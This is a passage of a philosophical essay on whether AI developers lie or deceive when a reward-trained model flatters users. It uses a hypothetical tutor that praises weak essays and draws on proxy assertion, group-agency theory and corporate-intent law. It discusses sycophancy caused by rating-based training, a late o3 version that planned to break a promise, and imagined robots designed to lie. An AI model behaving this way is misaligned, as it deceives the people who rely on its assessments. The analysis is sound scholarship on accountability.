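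Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, set a stricter standard. On a common account of assertion, a speaker intends the hearer to believe something partly because the hearer recognises that intention. Green and Michel argue that a proxy does not need such an elaborate intention. If Missouri taxes income at 6%, it is committed to demanding $3,000 from someone who earns $50,000, even if no official has looked at her case. When a tax collector writes to her, that commitment becomes a demand. The letter counts as the state's provided the state has authorised the collector to speak for it and the collector stays within its commitments.

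Green and Michel still expect a proxy to have some objective in speaking. They doubt that an automatic system that photographs speeding cars and sends out fines asserts anything, because it has no mental representations. They then imagine RobotCop, a police robot that patrols a motorway, questions drivers and decides between a warning and a fine. They would credit it with beliefs if its representations took the form of propositions and if it treated them as describing the world, could tell the relevant things apart, and drew inferences from its representations. They would credit it with objectives if it had similar representations of how the world should be. Their conclusion covers machines that engineers could build, and in 2022 they knew of none that existed.

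Even if the tutor met those conditions, its praise would count as the company's statement only if it stayed within the company's commitments. Suppose the company promised schools that the tutor would apply the exam board's criteria. It was then committed to telling this student that her essay was weak, so the false praise seems to fall outside its commitments and not to be its statement. That would be far too convenient for the company, which would speak through the tutor only when the tutor was right. Green and Michel can't want this result either, since they say that a tax official who manipulated the figures would have lied on the state's behalf, although Missouri's law never committed the state to demanding the false sum. It makes more sense to define the tutor's remit by subject, so that the company speaks through the tutor about essays even when the tutor gets them wrong.

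### Who stands behind the sentence?

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that anything capable of assertion must produce outputs whose function is to describe how things are, and must be open to sanction by those it deals with. A model that has only learned to predict text fails the first requirement. One that developers have fine-tuned for correctness may meet it, but still can't be sanctioned.

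In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) explain what Butlin and Viebahn mean by sanction. A speaker is open to sanction only if hearers keep track of its credibility, it is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for it. Chatbots may meet the first two conditions, because people notice how reliable they are and training on human feedback changes how they answer. A thermometer could also meet them if it had a button for reporting wrong readings and recalibrated itself after enough complaints, but the complaints would not be bad for it. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that a machine would probably have to be conscious, or care about something, before anything could be bad for it.

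The company looks like a much better candidate than the tutor. Schools compare tutors, the company reads the schools' reviews, and it loses contracts if its reputation is bad. (Whether a company can care about anything depends on whether groups can.) The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* similarly holds that whoever asserts something publicly should stake some reputation on it, which the company can do and the tutor can't.

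Butlin and Viebahn nevertheless see a difficulty for proxy accounts, which Williams and Bayne take up. Someone who reads out another person's script only relays that person's words. A proxy who has more freedom and interprets what the principal thinks is making her own assertions about the principal's beliefs, so she needs all the abilities of an ordinary speaker. The tutoring company supplied no script, and it has no opinion of the essay for the tutor to interpret.

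Firms often speak in a way that fits neither description. Suppose a surveying firm sends an employee to inspect a house, and she writes that the roof is sound. Nobody told her what to write, and nobody else at the firm has a view about the roof for her to report. The firm has still told the buyer that the roof is sound, because it sells her judgement as its own. The tutoring company sells essay assessments in much the same way. The comparison is imperfect because the surveyor can also make assertions of her own. A critic could say that the firm's statement depends on hers, but Nickel would reply that a narrow task requires only a narrow range of abilities.

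*LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues that language models cannot understand other minds because they cannot understand causes, and that they therefore cannot perform speech acts. But if Green and Michel are right about the tax collector, a proxy needs less insight into the hearer's mind than an ordinary speaker does.

General-purpose chatbots are a harder case for the proxy view. Williams and Bayne object that these chatbots usually have no clear principal, because no person is directly involved in producing their text. They think the proxy view works at best where an organisation deploys a chatbot to speak for it and endorses whatever it says. ChatGPT will write a speech in favour of a tax cut for one user and a speech against it for the next, and OpenAI has not asserted both. If ChatGPT tells a user that his soggy cereal cafe has potential, few people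 would report that OpenAI told him so. OpenAI might speak through ChatGPT about its own subscription prices, but it is much less plausible that it speaks through everything the model produces.

### What a speaker owes a hearer

In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr argues against proxy accounts on the grounds that a false statement normally wrongs a particular hearer, who can demand an apology or an excuse from a particular speaker. If someone tells a friend that the bank is open on Sundays, she is responsible to that friend, not to the public at large, for the truth of what she said. After a crash, by contrast, the whole community can demand that a reckless driver answer for it.

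Löhr accepts that Alexa can act as Amazon's proxy in a sale. If a customer orders chocolate and gets socks, Amazon owes the apology. But Löhr imagines "Alexa 2.0", a companion that keeps learning in its owner's home. It wrongly says the sun is shining, or agrees to turn on the oven at six and doesn't. Nobody at Amazon controlled or could have predicted these failures, and the manual warned buyers not to expect the device to get everything right immediately. If the errors went on for months, Amazon would be liable for a defective product, but Löhr thinks it makes no sense to resent the company for one wrong remark about the weather. Alexa 2.0 doesn't seem able to owe anybody the truth either. Löhr calls the result a "speech act responsibility gap".

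Löhr considers a dilemma in which people must either broaden the idea of responsibility to cover chatbots or conclude that chatbots don't speak. Löhr prefers the first option and says the second would leave no language for describing what chatbots do. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) similarly predicts that current theories of assertion will turn out to be too centred on human beings and that philosophers will find a notion wide enough to include machines. Williams and Bayne reply that somebody would first have to produce the wider theory and show that it was better than the existing ones. It's also not obvious what the student would gain from holding the tutor responsible, since the tutor could produce an apology but would lose nothing by doing so.

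The best reply is that a principal can owe something to a particular hearer without knowing who she is or what the proxy told her. The buyer of the house, unlike her neighbours, can complain that the surveyors told her the roof was sound, even if the firm's directors have never heard of her. The principal doesn't need to control the proxy's words either. Bart doesn't control Lisa's, and Green and Michel point out that there would be little reason to use a proxy if a recording would do. The tutoring company controls other things. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* lists training data, objectives, thresholds and the setting in which people use a system as human choices that remain central to liability. When the company sells the tutor's comments as assessments, it can take on a commitment to each student who receives one.

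Löhr's objection still applies where the seller has promised less. Someone who buys a companion that will need a year to learn has hardly received the kind of assurance Amazon gives about the weather. In that case, perhaps nobody has asserted anything, a possibility Nickel allowed for.

### If the conversation is make-believe

Even then, the chatbot may be taking part with its users in a kind of make-believe, as Mallory (2023) argues in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*. On this account, the text has no literal meaning, but users treat it as a prop, much as an audience treats an actor's banana as Brutus's dagger. The text needs no intention behind it to serve as a prop, just as the banana can serve as a dagger whatever the farmer who grew it intended.

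Mallory's main example is ELIZA, an early program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was alarmed when his secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed to it, and took her request as a sign of delusion. Mallory thinks she was no more deluded than a theatregoer who cries at a character's death. People can also use make-believe to learn about the real world, as when they find a town on a map by imagining Italy as a boot. On this view, "Siri says that the film is on at eight" is literally false, but a friend can still use it to get to the cinema on time.

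If Mallory is right, nobody lied to the student through the tutor's praise. The tutor told her something within the game, and perhaps lied, but only as Iago lies to Othello without lying to the audience. She still came away with a real belief about her real essay, so the company could have deceived her, just as it could if chatbots' words were meaningless.

Mallory accepts that some users believe they are talking to someone. A student who believed this would be wrong about the tutor as well as about her essay, and the company might have encouraged both mistakes.

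Williams and Bayne object that fictionalism treats a chatbot as a more convincing pocket calculator, although chatbots can defend, explain and retract what they appear to say. They instead call a chatbot's output "proto-assertion" and compare it to the speech of a toddler who answers "zoo!" when a parent asks about her day. Green and Michel doubt that anything can be partly a promise or an assertion. The company's role doesn't depend on who is right, just as a father who teaches his toddler to say "Daddy out" to the landlord deceives the landlord however little the child understands.

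### Lying for the boss

Roy Sorensen argues that philosophers require liars to intend to deceive because they concentrate on one speaker making one assertion to one listener. In an organisation, one person can tell the lie while another wants to deceive. An employee who lies for her boss need not share the boss's motive, and her lie shows loyalty even if nobody believes it. For example, a receptionist might tell a creditor that the manager is abroad when he is hiding in his office. She is lying even if she doesn't care whether the creditor believes her and only the manager wants to deceive him.

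On the developer answer, the false statement can come from the model and the intention from the company. Green and Michel describe RobotCops that might be designed this way. When a driver disputed a speeding accusation, the robots would reply, a quarter of the time and at random to avoid exposure, that their radar had registered the car at ten kilometres an hour over the limit, whether or not this was true and whether or not they believed it. Green and Michel define lying as asserting something one doesn't believe, and they don't require an intention to deceive, so such a robot could lie even if only its designers wanted to mislead drivers.

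For the tutor, it matters whose belief the definition refers to. The company has no belief about any particular essay, so if its belief is the relevant one, the company lies every time the tutor comments, even when the tutor praises a strong essay. It makes more sense to look at the tutor's own state, as Green and Michel do with RobotCop. The tutor would then be lying on the company's behalf if its internal representation of the essay as weak amounted to a belief and the tutor could make assertions.

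But the receptionist's manager chose the falsehood, knew it was false and told her to say it, while the tutoring company did none of these things. A closer comparison is a clothes shop that pays its staff commission. An assistant tells a customer that an ill-fitting jacket suits him, though nobody asked her to. The owner introduced the commission to raise sales and may have guessed that it would lead to some flattery. Reward pressure acts on a model roughly as the commission acts on the assistant.

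The assistant, however, certainly meant to mislead the customer. If the owner replaces her with a chatbot, the false praise may continue without her intention, and the owner doesn't acquire that intention merely because nobody else has it. The developer answer needs separate evidence that the owner wanted customers misled. A model like the late version of o3, which wrote out a plan to make a promise and break it, fits the assistant's role better than the tutor does, but the intention would then be the model's.

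### Answering for a mistake

A company can be answerable for a statement it never intended. Nickel imagines an airline whose ticket-selling system fails to account for a recent price rise. The airline then claims the sales aren't binding because they didn't reflect its intentions. Nickel warns that companies may use artificial speakers to create this kind of confusion. The airline may well have to honour the old price, but it didn't lie to its customers by quoting it. Likewise, if the tutoring company speaks through its tutor, it owes the student a correction and probably an apology. To prove that the company lied to her on the traditional definition, she would also have to show that it disbelieved the praise and meant her to believe it.

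Companies often try to limit their responsibility with a disclaimer such as "the assistant can make mistakes", but the company is still the speaker. A firm that printed "our surveyors can make mistakes" on its reports would still be telling buyers about the condition of their roofs. To stop being the speaker, the tutoring company would have to say that the tutor's comments are not assessments, and schools would then have little reason to pay for them.

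A warning can still reduce a speaker's obligation to the listener. Someone who says "I think the bank is open, but check" has promised less than someone who says it is open. How far a warning reduces the obligation depends on how well it describes the risk. In the worked example, nearly half of the trained tutor's praise was undeserved. But "can make mistakes" suggests occasional errors in either direction, so it gives a student no reason to distrust praise more than criticism.

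The disclaimer also differs from the praise because people at the company wrote and approved it. Suppose they had measured the tutor and chosen the vague wording so that students would keep trusting its praise. They would then have deceived students with a true sentence of their own, and identifying the speaker would not require a theory of proxy assertion.

The presence or absence of a disclaimer doesn't show whether a company intended to mislead anyone, since swindlers use disclaimers too. But the wording and position of a disclaimer can be evidence of intent. A company would be unlikely to print "This tutor overrates weak essays, so show your work to a teacher" beside the tutor's praise if it wanted students to believe that praise.

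## Can a laboratory, as a group, know and intend enough to deceive?

People at the tutoring company wrote the disclaimer, so they can have meant something by it, but nobody there wrote the praise. For the company to have deceived the student with the praise, the company itself must have the beliefs and intentions that deception requires. Premise 5 is that it does. Each member of staff may have only part of them, but some philosophers argue that an organisation can still have beliefs and aims of its own, including some that most of its members don't share.

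### Three teams vote

Christian List and Philip Pettit call an organisation of this kind a group agent. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List counts anything as an agent if it has states that represent how things are, others that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. A firm that studies its market, sets targets and hires people to meet them seems to qualify, but the pedestrians on a street do not. Economists and political scientists explain what firms and states do by crediting them with beliefs and goals. List argues that if no other explanation works as well, we have a provisional reason to think those beliefs and goals are real, just as physicists have reason to believe in gravity.

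A voting puzzle known as the discursive dilemma suggests that "the firm believes" is more than shorthand for what its people believe, although a sceptic could argue otherwise. Suppose a laboratory has to decide whether its training misleads users. Its three teams agree that it does if and only if raters reward flattery and flattery misleads users.

| | Raters reward flattery | Flattery misleads users | So our training misleads users |
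|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Team B | Yes | No | No |
| Team C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each team's answers are consistent, but the majority answers contradict each other. The lab could avoid the contradiction by voting only on the conclusion, and it would then hold that its training doesn't mislead users. Or it could vote on the premises and draw the conclusion from them, and it would then hold that its training does mislead users, although two of its three teams deny this.

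With one more premise, the lab can reach a conclusion that no team accepts. Suppose the training misleads users only if they also rely on the model's answers, and each team rejects a different one of the three premises. Every premise still passes by two votes to one, so the lab concludes that it misleads users while all three teams think it doesn't. The lab's conclusion depends entirely on the teams' votes on the premises, and can't be worked out from their views on whether it misleads users alone.

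*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency*, which reports an empirical test of the dilemma, concludes more modestly that the dilemma shows people expect more consistency from individuals than from majority voting. It treats this as a problem for the design of institutions, not as evidence of group minds. The lab's later conduct would help to show which description fits. If the lab removes claims about accuracy from its advertising after the vote, the verdict is guiding its actions as a belief would. If nothing changes, the vote may show only how the voting rule works.

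The vote concerns what the lab believes, and deception also needs an aim. A group might acquire one in the same piecemeal way. Suppose the tutoring company's sales team sets a target for keeping students with weak essays, and its research team finds that these students stay only while they overrate their work. If a planning process combines the target with the finding and picks the training that keeps students overrating themselves, the company has made their false beliefs a means to its end. The sales team may never have seen the finding, and the researchers may dislike the target. But something has to bring the two together. While they stay in separate folders, the company has a goal and a piece of information but no plan to mislead anyone. (Courts meet a version of this problem when they decide what a company knew.)

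Other accounts tie a group's intentions more closely to its members. As Hyska (2023) explains in *On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself*, Bratman holds that two people share an intention to do something only if, among other things, each of them intends it. For Margaret Gilbert, the members must be jointly committed, which requires each to have openly expressed a willingness to be committed and all of them to know this about one another. Neither condition is met when the sales target and the research finding combine without anyone intending or agreeing to mislead students. On these accounts, a lab cannot acquire an intention through its paperwork alone, but on Gilbert's, it could also avoid having one by making sure that nobody ever proposed it openly.

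### What a group lie requires

According to Jennifer Lackey's definition, which Hormio (2022) discusses in *Group Lies and the Narrative Constraint*, a group lies to someone if and only if it tells them something it believes is false and intends to be deceptive about the matter in doing so. A group can be deceptive by concealing information as well as by trying to create a false belief.

Philosophers dispute what the first clause should cover. Lackey allows that a group can state something through a spokesperson who has authority over the subject and reasonably intends to convey it. Critics object that this counts hints as statements. Suppose the tutoring company truthfully writes in its brochure that researchers tested the tutor on 10,000 essays, and leaves schools to infer, wrongly, that the results were good. The company conveys this falsehood without stating it. On a narrower account,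 a group asserts only what its spokesperson explicitly presents as true and takes responsibility for on its behalf. "This is an excellent essay" is explicit enough to count as an assertion on either account. If the tutor's feedback had instead been that the student's opening was confident, and she had inferred that the essay was good, the company would not have lied on the narrower account, but it could still have deceived her.

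Philosophers disagree more deeply about the belief clause. Lackey describes a standard case in *Group belief* (Oxford University Press). A philosophy department agrees that Jane Smith is the best-qualified applicant to its graduate programme, although none of its members believes this. They all think she is the applicant the administration is most likely to approve. The department defends her merits to the administration and works hard to recruit her. Gilbert and others would say that the department believes Smith is the best qualified, because they hold that a group believes what its members jointly accept as its view.

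Lackey objects with a slightly fictionalised story about the tobacco company Philip Morris. Its directors all believe that smoking causes lung cancer. Because of the money at stake, they agree on an official company position that smoking is neither highly addictive nor harmful, and the company says so in its advertisements. If joint acceptance were belief, the company would believe its own advertisements and so would not be lying.

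Schwengerer (2022), in *Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief*, accepts that result and argues that the company is guilty of forming its belief improperly, not of lying. On one reading of the story, the company has the scientific evidence but fails to adjust its beliefs to it. On another, only the directors have the evidence, and the company lacks evidence it should have, like a physicist who protects a pet theory by avoiding every talk and article that might refute it.

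This description is too lenient on Philip Morris, whose directors adopted the position so that the company could tell the public something they knew to be false. It does fit a tutoring company that never measures how often its tutor's praise is deserved. Such a company may sincerely believe what it tells schools, but it is at fault for avoiding evidence that a seller of assessments ought to have.

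On Lackey's own account, a group has less choice about what it believes. It believes something if a significant percentage of its operative members, those with authority over the matter, believe it on grounds that fit together. By this standard, the lab in the vote probably does not believe that its training misleads users, because only Team A believes it.

A lab that reasons from its premises does reach that belief, but Lackey distrusts this method too, since a lab could keep changing its voting rule until it got the belief it wanted. A review of Lackey's *The Epistemology of Groups* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* replies that a group need not be free to do this. If the lab's charter fixes the rule and the teams vote sincerely, nobody can choose the outcome. That seems right, and it means a lab could lie by denying a conclusion that most of its teams also deny, provided the lab itself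 believed the conclusion.

### The agency head and the scientists

Hormio argues that the United States Environmental Protection Agency lied in 2019, even though the man speaking for it may have believed what he said. The agency's new head, a former coal lobbyist with the authority to speak for it, announced that climate change was not a top environmental crisis. The agency's scientists had been writing reports to the contrary for years.

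The argument applies to highly organised groups that claim expertise. Such a group's statement is honest only if it fits what the group has said before, what it knows and what its relevant parts believe, or if the group gives a coherent reason for the change. The group must also have formed its position in good faith from the best available evidence. Hormio imagines a fossil fuel company whose directors sincerely regard climate science as a socialist ploy against free markets. The company's scientists have confirmed the science in an internal report, but the directors publish an advertisement that calls it poorly understood. Hormio says the scientists are the operative members on whether the science is sound, while the directors only decide how the company should respond, so the company believes the science and the advertisement is a lie.

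This account of what the company knows is persuasive, because appointing a director who disbelieves the scientists shouldn't erase their findings. But Hormio also says that the agency's intention to deceive consists in the incoherence between its statement and its knowledge, whatever its head intended. That is harder to accept, because two departments of a badly run firm can contradict each other without any plan to mislead. Hormio partly allows for this by excusing groups that are new or confused, and by treating a wide gap between statement and knowledge, or a repeated falsehood, as the mark of a lie. Both are evidence of an intention to deceive, but a dogmatic organisation could show both without having one.

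If the New York Times's sources are right, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought before release that the HH version of GPT-4o was too sycophantic. By Hormio's standard, if that view reached the people who chose HH, OpenAI knew that HH flattered users, whatever its executives personally believed. Publicly denying this would then have been dishonest. But this knowledge was about how HH treated users in general, and did not include an opinion on whether a specific idea, such as a soggy cereal cafe, had potential.

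Philosophers who count bald-faced lies as lies would drop Lackey's third clause, the intention to be deceptive. A company might tell such a lie by denying cheating that everyone knows about, because only an admission would expose it to punishment. Dropping the clause makes it easier to say that a company lied, but not that it deceived anyone.

### When the parts of a lie are in different places

Hyska describes a pharmaceutical company whose spokesperson faces an unexpected question at a press conference about whether the company's slow-release opioid is safe if someone crushes the pill's coating. She has authority to answer but doesn't know, so she makes her best guess about what the company believes and says yes. Most of the directors know from confidential tests that crushing the coating makes overdose and addiction more likely. Through her, the company has said something it believes to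 be false, and the directors don't know she has said it.

On Bratman's and Gilbert's accounts the company had no intention to deceive, so by Lackey's definition it didn't lie. That seems fair if the spokesperson's ignorance was an accident. Hyska then supposes that an executive kept her uninformed so that nobody could say the company meant to deceive the public. On a functionalist account, which identifies a group's intentions by the part they play in the whole organisation's behaviour, the company might have intended to deceive. But Lackey holds that a group can act through another party only where it can authorise that party to act for it. People can authorise someone to speak for them but not to believe for them, and Hyska thinks they can't authorise anyone to intend for them either. Lackey therefore can't easily use a functionalist account to conclude that the company lied.

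The developer answer still holds in this case, because the executive deceived people even if the company did not. The tutoring company might have someone like him. If its head of product knew that the praise was unreliable and kept the sales staff from finding out, he would have deceived the schools through them, whether or not groups can have minds.

Without such a person, the tutor's case is harder than Hyska's. In hers, the pharmaceutical company's directors had the facts and its spokesperson didn't. At the tutoring company, the model that talks to the student has the information that her essay is weak, and the directors have never heard of the essay. Any aim about what students believe belongs to the company, but the information that would make this praise a deception is in the model.

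### The model as an expert department

One way to bring the two together is to count the model's representation as the company's knowledge. A hospital knows a patient's blood type once its laboratory has tested the sample and filed the result, even if no manager has looked at it. Hormio calls this operating knowledge and illustrates it with a choir of 50 singers, three of whom book the concerts. The choir knows its provisional dates for the autumn although most of the singers don't. A group can even have operating knowledge that no current member has, if it is in files that the right people could consult. So the fact that the tutor isn't a person doesn't rule out counting its representation as the company's knowledge.

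For Hormio, however, such knowledge must belong to the relevant role and connect with the appropriate lines of communication. Judging essays is the tutor's role, but its internal assessment reaches no one, and the only message it sends is "excellent". The tutor is like an expert who writes "weak" in a private notebook and "excellent" in her report. Nobody would say that her employer knew the essay was weak, and if anything, she has misinformed her employer too.

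Suppose the company ran a reliable probe on every essay and stored the reading beside the tutor's reply. Its records would then show "weak" next to the praise sent to the student, and Hormio's requirement of coherence would count against the company. Awkwardly, this means that a company that builds instruments to check its model becomes able to lie about individual essays, while one that never looks does not. Schwengerer's point about evidence that a group should have can explain why refusing to look is also a fault, though a different one from lying.

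Lackey's restrictions are tighter. In *When Do Groups Know* (The Philosophers' Magazine), she argues that groups can't pick and choose their evidence, because what their members know constrains them. For example, Philip Morris has a reason to put warnings on cigarette packets even if every director refuses to accept it as the company's reason. This argument counts against a company that ignores what its staff know, but it doesn't cover a fact that no member of staff knows, unless the tutor is itself a member with beliefs.

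Even if the company knew that the essay was weak, to count as deceiving it would have to use that knowledge in pursuing its aim. In the worked example, the trained tutor praised about 98% of strong essays and 77% of weak ones. If the tutor's assessment of an essay affected its verdict at all, it made undeserved praise slightly less likely. If a tutor instead reserved its warmest praise for the weakest essays, its assessment would help produce the falsehood. A company that had planned such a system and understood how it worked would look much more like a single agent acting on what it knew.

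### Knowing that many answers are false

Perhaps the company doesn't need a view of each essay. A market trader who sells batteries as fully charged, knowing that 44 in every 100 are flat, is dishonest with his customers even though he doesn't know which ones are flat. The tutoring company is in the same position once it has measured its tutor and found, as in the worked example, that 44% of the praise was undeserved. The lab that voted on its premises would also have this kind of general belief.

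But a general belief doesn't satisfy Lackey's second clause. If 44% of the praise is undeserved, the company should think that any particular piece of praise is probably deserved, so it does not believe that "excellent" is false. In a school where three-quarters of the essays were weak, about 70% of the same tutor's praise would be undeserved. Some philosophers hold that a speaker can lie by stating something she considers more likely false than true. By that standard, the company would have an insincere attitude to the praise at the second school but not at the first, even though the tutor's training and the company's intentions were the same at both.

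Carson's definition of deception gives a better result, because the deceiver only has to lack the belief that she gives someone else. A company that sees a 56% chance that a student's essay is excellent hardly believes that it is. The company's general knowledge is therefore enough at either school, provided that it intends students to believe the praise.

Adding up the beliefs of a company's staff can also produce contradictions. Lackey imagines 99 prison guards who all believe that exactly one of three inmates is planning an escape. A third of them suspect Alan, a third Bart and a third Chris, so two-thirds think Alan isn't planning one, and likewise for Bart and Chris. If the group believed whatever most of its members believed, it would believe both that one of the three was planning an escape and that none of them was. Lackey avoids the contradiction by requiring the members' grounds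 to be coherent when taken together, so the guards as a group don't justifiably believe that an escape is being planned.

This rule would give the tutoring company a strange excuse. Suppose one team thinks the tutor overrates only history essays, another only science essays, and the third only literature essays. Everyone at the company knows that some of the praise is misleading, but their grounds conflict, so on Lackey's account the company does not believe it. It seems more natural to say that the company knows there is a fault but doesn't know where it is. That knowledge would be enough to make an unqualified promise of accuracy dishonest.

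A company can also be wrong about its own beliefs. Hyska points out that every director might know of a danger while assuming the others don't. On Lackey's account, the company then believes the danger is real, but it may also believe that it doesn't believe this. If the tutoring company's directors had each seen the accuracy figures in private and never discussed them, the company would have the general belief that this repair requires, but it could hardly have a collective plan to take advantage of that belief.

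### Deceiving people about the service

The company could instead have deceived people about what it was selling. Suppose its website promises "honest assessments of students' work", and the employees who wrote that had measured the tutor, knew it gave undeserved praise on a large scale, and wanted schools to believe the promise so that they would buy the tutor. This would satisfy all three of Lackey's clauses. Hicks and colleagues make a similar charge of bullshit about the nature of the enterprise, but the accusation here concerns a specific promise about a product.

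But a student can be misled about the service without being misled about her essay. To show that the company deceived her about the essay, one would have to connect its promise about the service with the praise her essay received.

Two cases show when that connection holds. One butcher sets his scales to read too high and tells customers they are accurate. He deceives every customer about the weight of her meat, even if an assistant serves her while he is on holiday, because he meant the scales to produce such false beliefs. Another butcher buys cheap scales that sometimes read too high and sometimes too low, and he also advertises them as accurate. He deceives his customers about the scales' accuracy. A customer who gets too little meat has a false belief about its weight, partly because of his lie, but he did not intend her to have that belief.

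The tutoring company resembles the first butcher if it chose the training to make students overrate their essays, and the second if it only wanted good ratings and hid the tutor's faults to protect its sales. Saying that the company deceives people about its service therefore identifies a clear deceiver, but doesn't show that anyone intended the tutor's misrepresentations. That deception also depends on what the company tells people, so a developer that published an accurate account of its model's flattery would not be deceiving anyone about the service, even if the model kept flattering its users.

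### If the model is an agent too

List argues that group agents and AI systems have much in common. Both can be agents without being individual human beings, and a group agent even resembles an AI system that runs on people and procedures instead of electronics. This comparison makes it easier to take seriously the idea that a lab has beliefs, but harder to attribute the model's beliefs to the lab as well.

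List holds that an AI system above a certain level of autonomy is a new agent, distinct from those who designed it. Parents do much to shape their daughter, but once she has grown up, her actions are normally her own responsibility. List also notes that a group agent consists of people, whereas people usually only design an AI system and set it going. The votes of three teams can therefore amount to a lab's belief, but the lab's training choices only cause the model's state, and causing another agent to know something is not the same as knowing it.

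Even if the model is an agent, its knowledge could still count as the lab's, since employees are agents too. A surveying firm knows what its surveyor has found because she has a role in the firm and reports to it. A model could perhaps have such a role, but its internal representation would still have to reach the rest of the organisation. If the model is only an advanced tool, as List thinks some weaker systems are, its states might count as the lab's in the way that the contents of a file do, provided that somebody can consult them. Either way, the company does not know the tutor's unread assessment.

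The difference matters more for the aim than for the knowledge. If the late version of o3 intended to break its promise, it had both the knowledge and the aim. OpenAI need not have shared either, just as the owner of the clothes shop need not share his assistant's intention to mislead a customer.

### Blaming the company and blaming its people

Talk of what a group knew can protect the people in it. Hyska recalls two of Lackey's examples. After Volkswagen cheated in emissions tests, the company blamed "a couple of software engineers", which protected everyone else. National Semiconductor, which had sold untested chips to the US Defense Department, accepted complete responsibility as a company and denied that any individual employee deserved blame. An AI developer could likewise blame the engineer who set the reward, or apologise as a company so that nobody asks who approved the release.

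Blaming a group need not reduce the blame left for its members, however. Philip Pettit argues in *Responsibility Incorporated* that holding a company responsible isn't redundant even when some of its members are also responsible for their parts, because members may have excuses that the company lacks. List would hold people responsible for what a group does if they carried it out knowingly and willingly, authorised it, or designed the organisation that did it. People who operate, approve or build an AI system have the same three roles.

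List recounts the 1987 sinking of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise in the English Channel, which killed almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company that ran the ferry, but nobody bore what seemed an adequate degree of legal responsibility. Such cases give a good reason to hold companies responsible in their own right, but not to credit them with an intention to do harm, since the ferry company was at fault without wanting anyone to drown.

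In the lab's vote, Team B's members can say they honestly believed flattery was harmless, and Team C's members can say they honestly believed raters didn't reward it. The lab can't use either excuse, because it accepted both premises. Team A's members can't plead ignorance, because they thought the training misled users. If they kept running it and said nothing, they are responsible for that, even if the lab as a whole never intended to mislead anyone.

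## How does the law find a company's intention in an automated system?

Many crimes and civil wrongs require knowledge or intention, and companies commit some of them, so judges have to decide what a company knew or meant even though philosophers disagree about whether a company has a mind. Courts developed most of their methods for companies whose employees spoke for them, and are now starting to apply those methods to software.

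### Whose mind counts?

The oldest method is to find someone so senior that a court can treat his state of mind as the company's. English judges call this person the company's "directing mind and will". In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), a shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price, ran out of the discounted packets and charged a customer the full amount. The store manager had failed to check the shelves, but Tesco escaped conviction because the House of Lords held that he was too junior for his failure to count as the company's own.

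Some statutes let courts look further down the hierarchy. Several in Australia treat the state of mind of any officer, employee or agent as the company's. But Bant (2025) notes in *Rethinking Corporate Groups* that they still require a single individual who had the whole of that state of mind. They would cover a tutoring company whose head of product knows the praise is unreliable and hides this from schools, but not one in which each employee knows only some of the facts.

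American courts have sometimes combined what individual employees know and treated the total as the company's knowledge. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for a smaller sum. The bank had to report withdrawals of that size but didn't. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew whatever its employees knew between them, so if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and a colleague knew another, the bank knew both. The appeal court approved this instruction, reasoning that companies divide up knowledge in order to work and that a company knows the sum of those parts.

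Critics reply that pooling what several innocent employees know can give a company a guilty mind. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington rejected pooled knowledge in a case against a government contractor, Science Applications International Corporation, objecting that the government could then prove a knowing falsehood by combining information from officials who had never been in contact. Even the bank's conviction rested on more than pooled knowledge, because the offence had to be wilful, and on that point the court also relied on evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duty.

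Suppose one employee of the tutoring company knows that students reward praise, and another knows that half the essays are weak. A court that pooled their knowledge could say that the company knew both facts, even if nobody there had ever connected them. Pooling can show that a company had the information it needed to prevent the false praise, but not that anyone planned it.

In the Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), B2C2's software was trading unattended on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange when a fault cut off the exchange's price data. The software sold ether, a digital currency, for bitcoin at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day and argued in court that the buyers had been mistaken about the price and that B2C2 could not take advantage of their mistake.

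The software couldn't know about anyone's mistake, so the majority of the Court of Appeal looked to the man who had programmed it. He had set the extreme price as a fallback for times when the program lacked market data. The judges asked whether he knew, when he set it, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept it, and whether he meant to profit from the mistake. They found that he did neither, and B2C2 won.

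On this approach, the programmer can have a guilty state of mind without knowing who the buyers will be, just as a spammer can intend to deceive readers he has never heard of. A court could therefore ask what the tutoring company's engineer knew about undeserved praise when she chose the reward, even though she never saw this student's essay. But the majority stressed that B2C2's program did only what its programmer had told it to, whereas the engineer never wrote a rule about praise. Her state of mind would explain why the company trained the tutor on ratings, but very little about a trick that nobody foresaw, such as misquoting the marking criteria.

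### Reading a company's mind from its systems

Bant proposes that courts look at the systems, policies and practices a company actually runs, instead of searching for a person who held the relevant intention. On her model, which she calls systems intentionality, these reveal the company's state of mind. They are the form its intention takes, and not only evidence of it, because a company has no natural mind in which a separate intention could exist.

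Bant compares the company to a cook following a recipe. Anyone watching can tell the cook means to bake a cake, whether the cook beats the eggs by hand, uses a machine, or leaves the job to a helper who secretly hopes the cake will fail. If the cook claims to be making a cake but keeps making pancakes without changing the recipe, the pancakes no longer look like a mistake.

A judge who follows this model can look at evidence such as the system's default settings, the steps its owner left out, and what the owner did when things went wrong. The judge does not need to find a guilty programmer or treat the code as having a mind. Bant distinguishes two levels of intention. A company always runs its system deliberately in a general sense, but whether it intended a particular result depends on the features of that system. She presumes that a company knows whatever its system needs in order to work,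 and she would make the company prove that a result was an accident.

The model had its first major test in the High Court of Australia's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). Productivity Partners ran a college that sold online courses costing up to $20,000. The government paid the fees directly to the college, and any student still enrolled two weeks into a unit owed the government the fees plus 20%. Sales agents earned commission on students who stayed enrolled past that date. Some agents misled people or signed up students who lacked the skills for the course.

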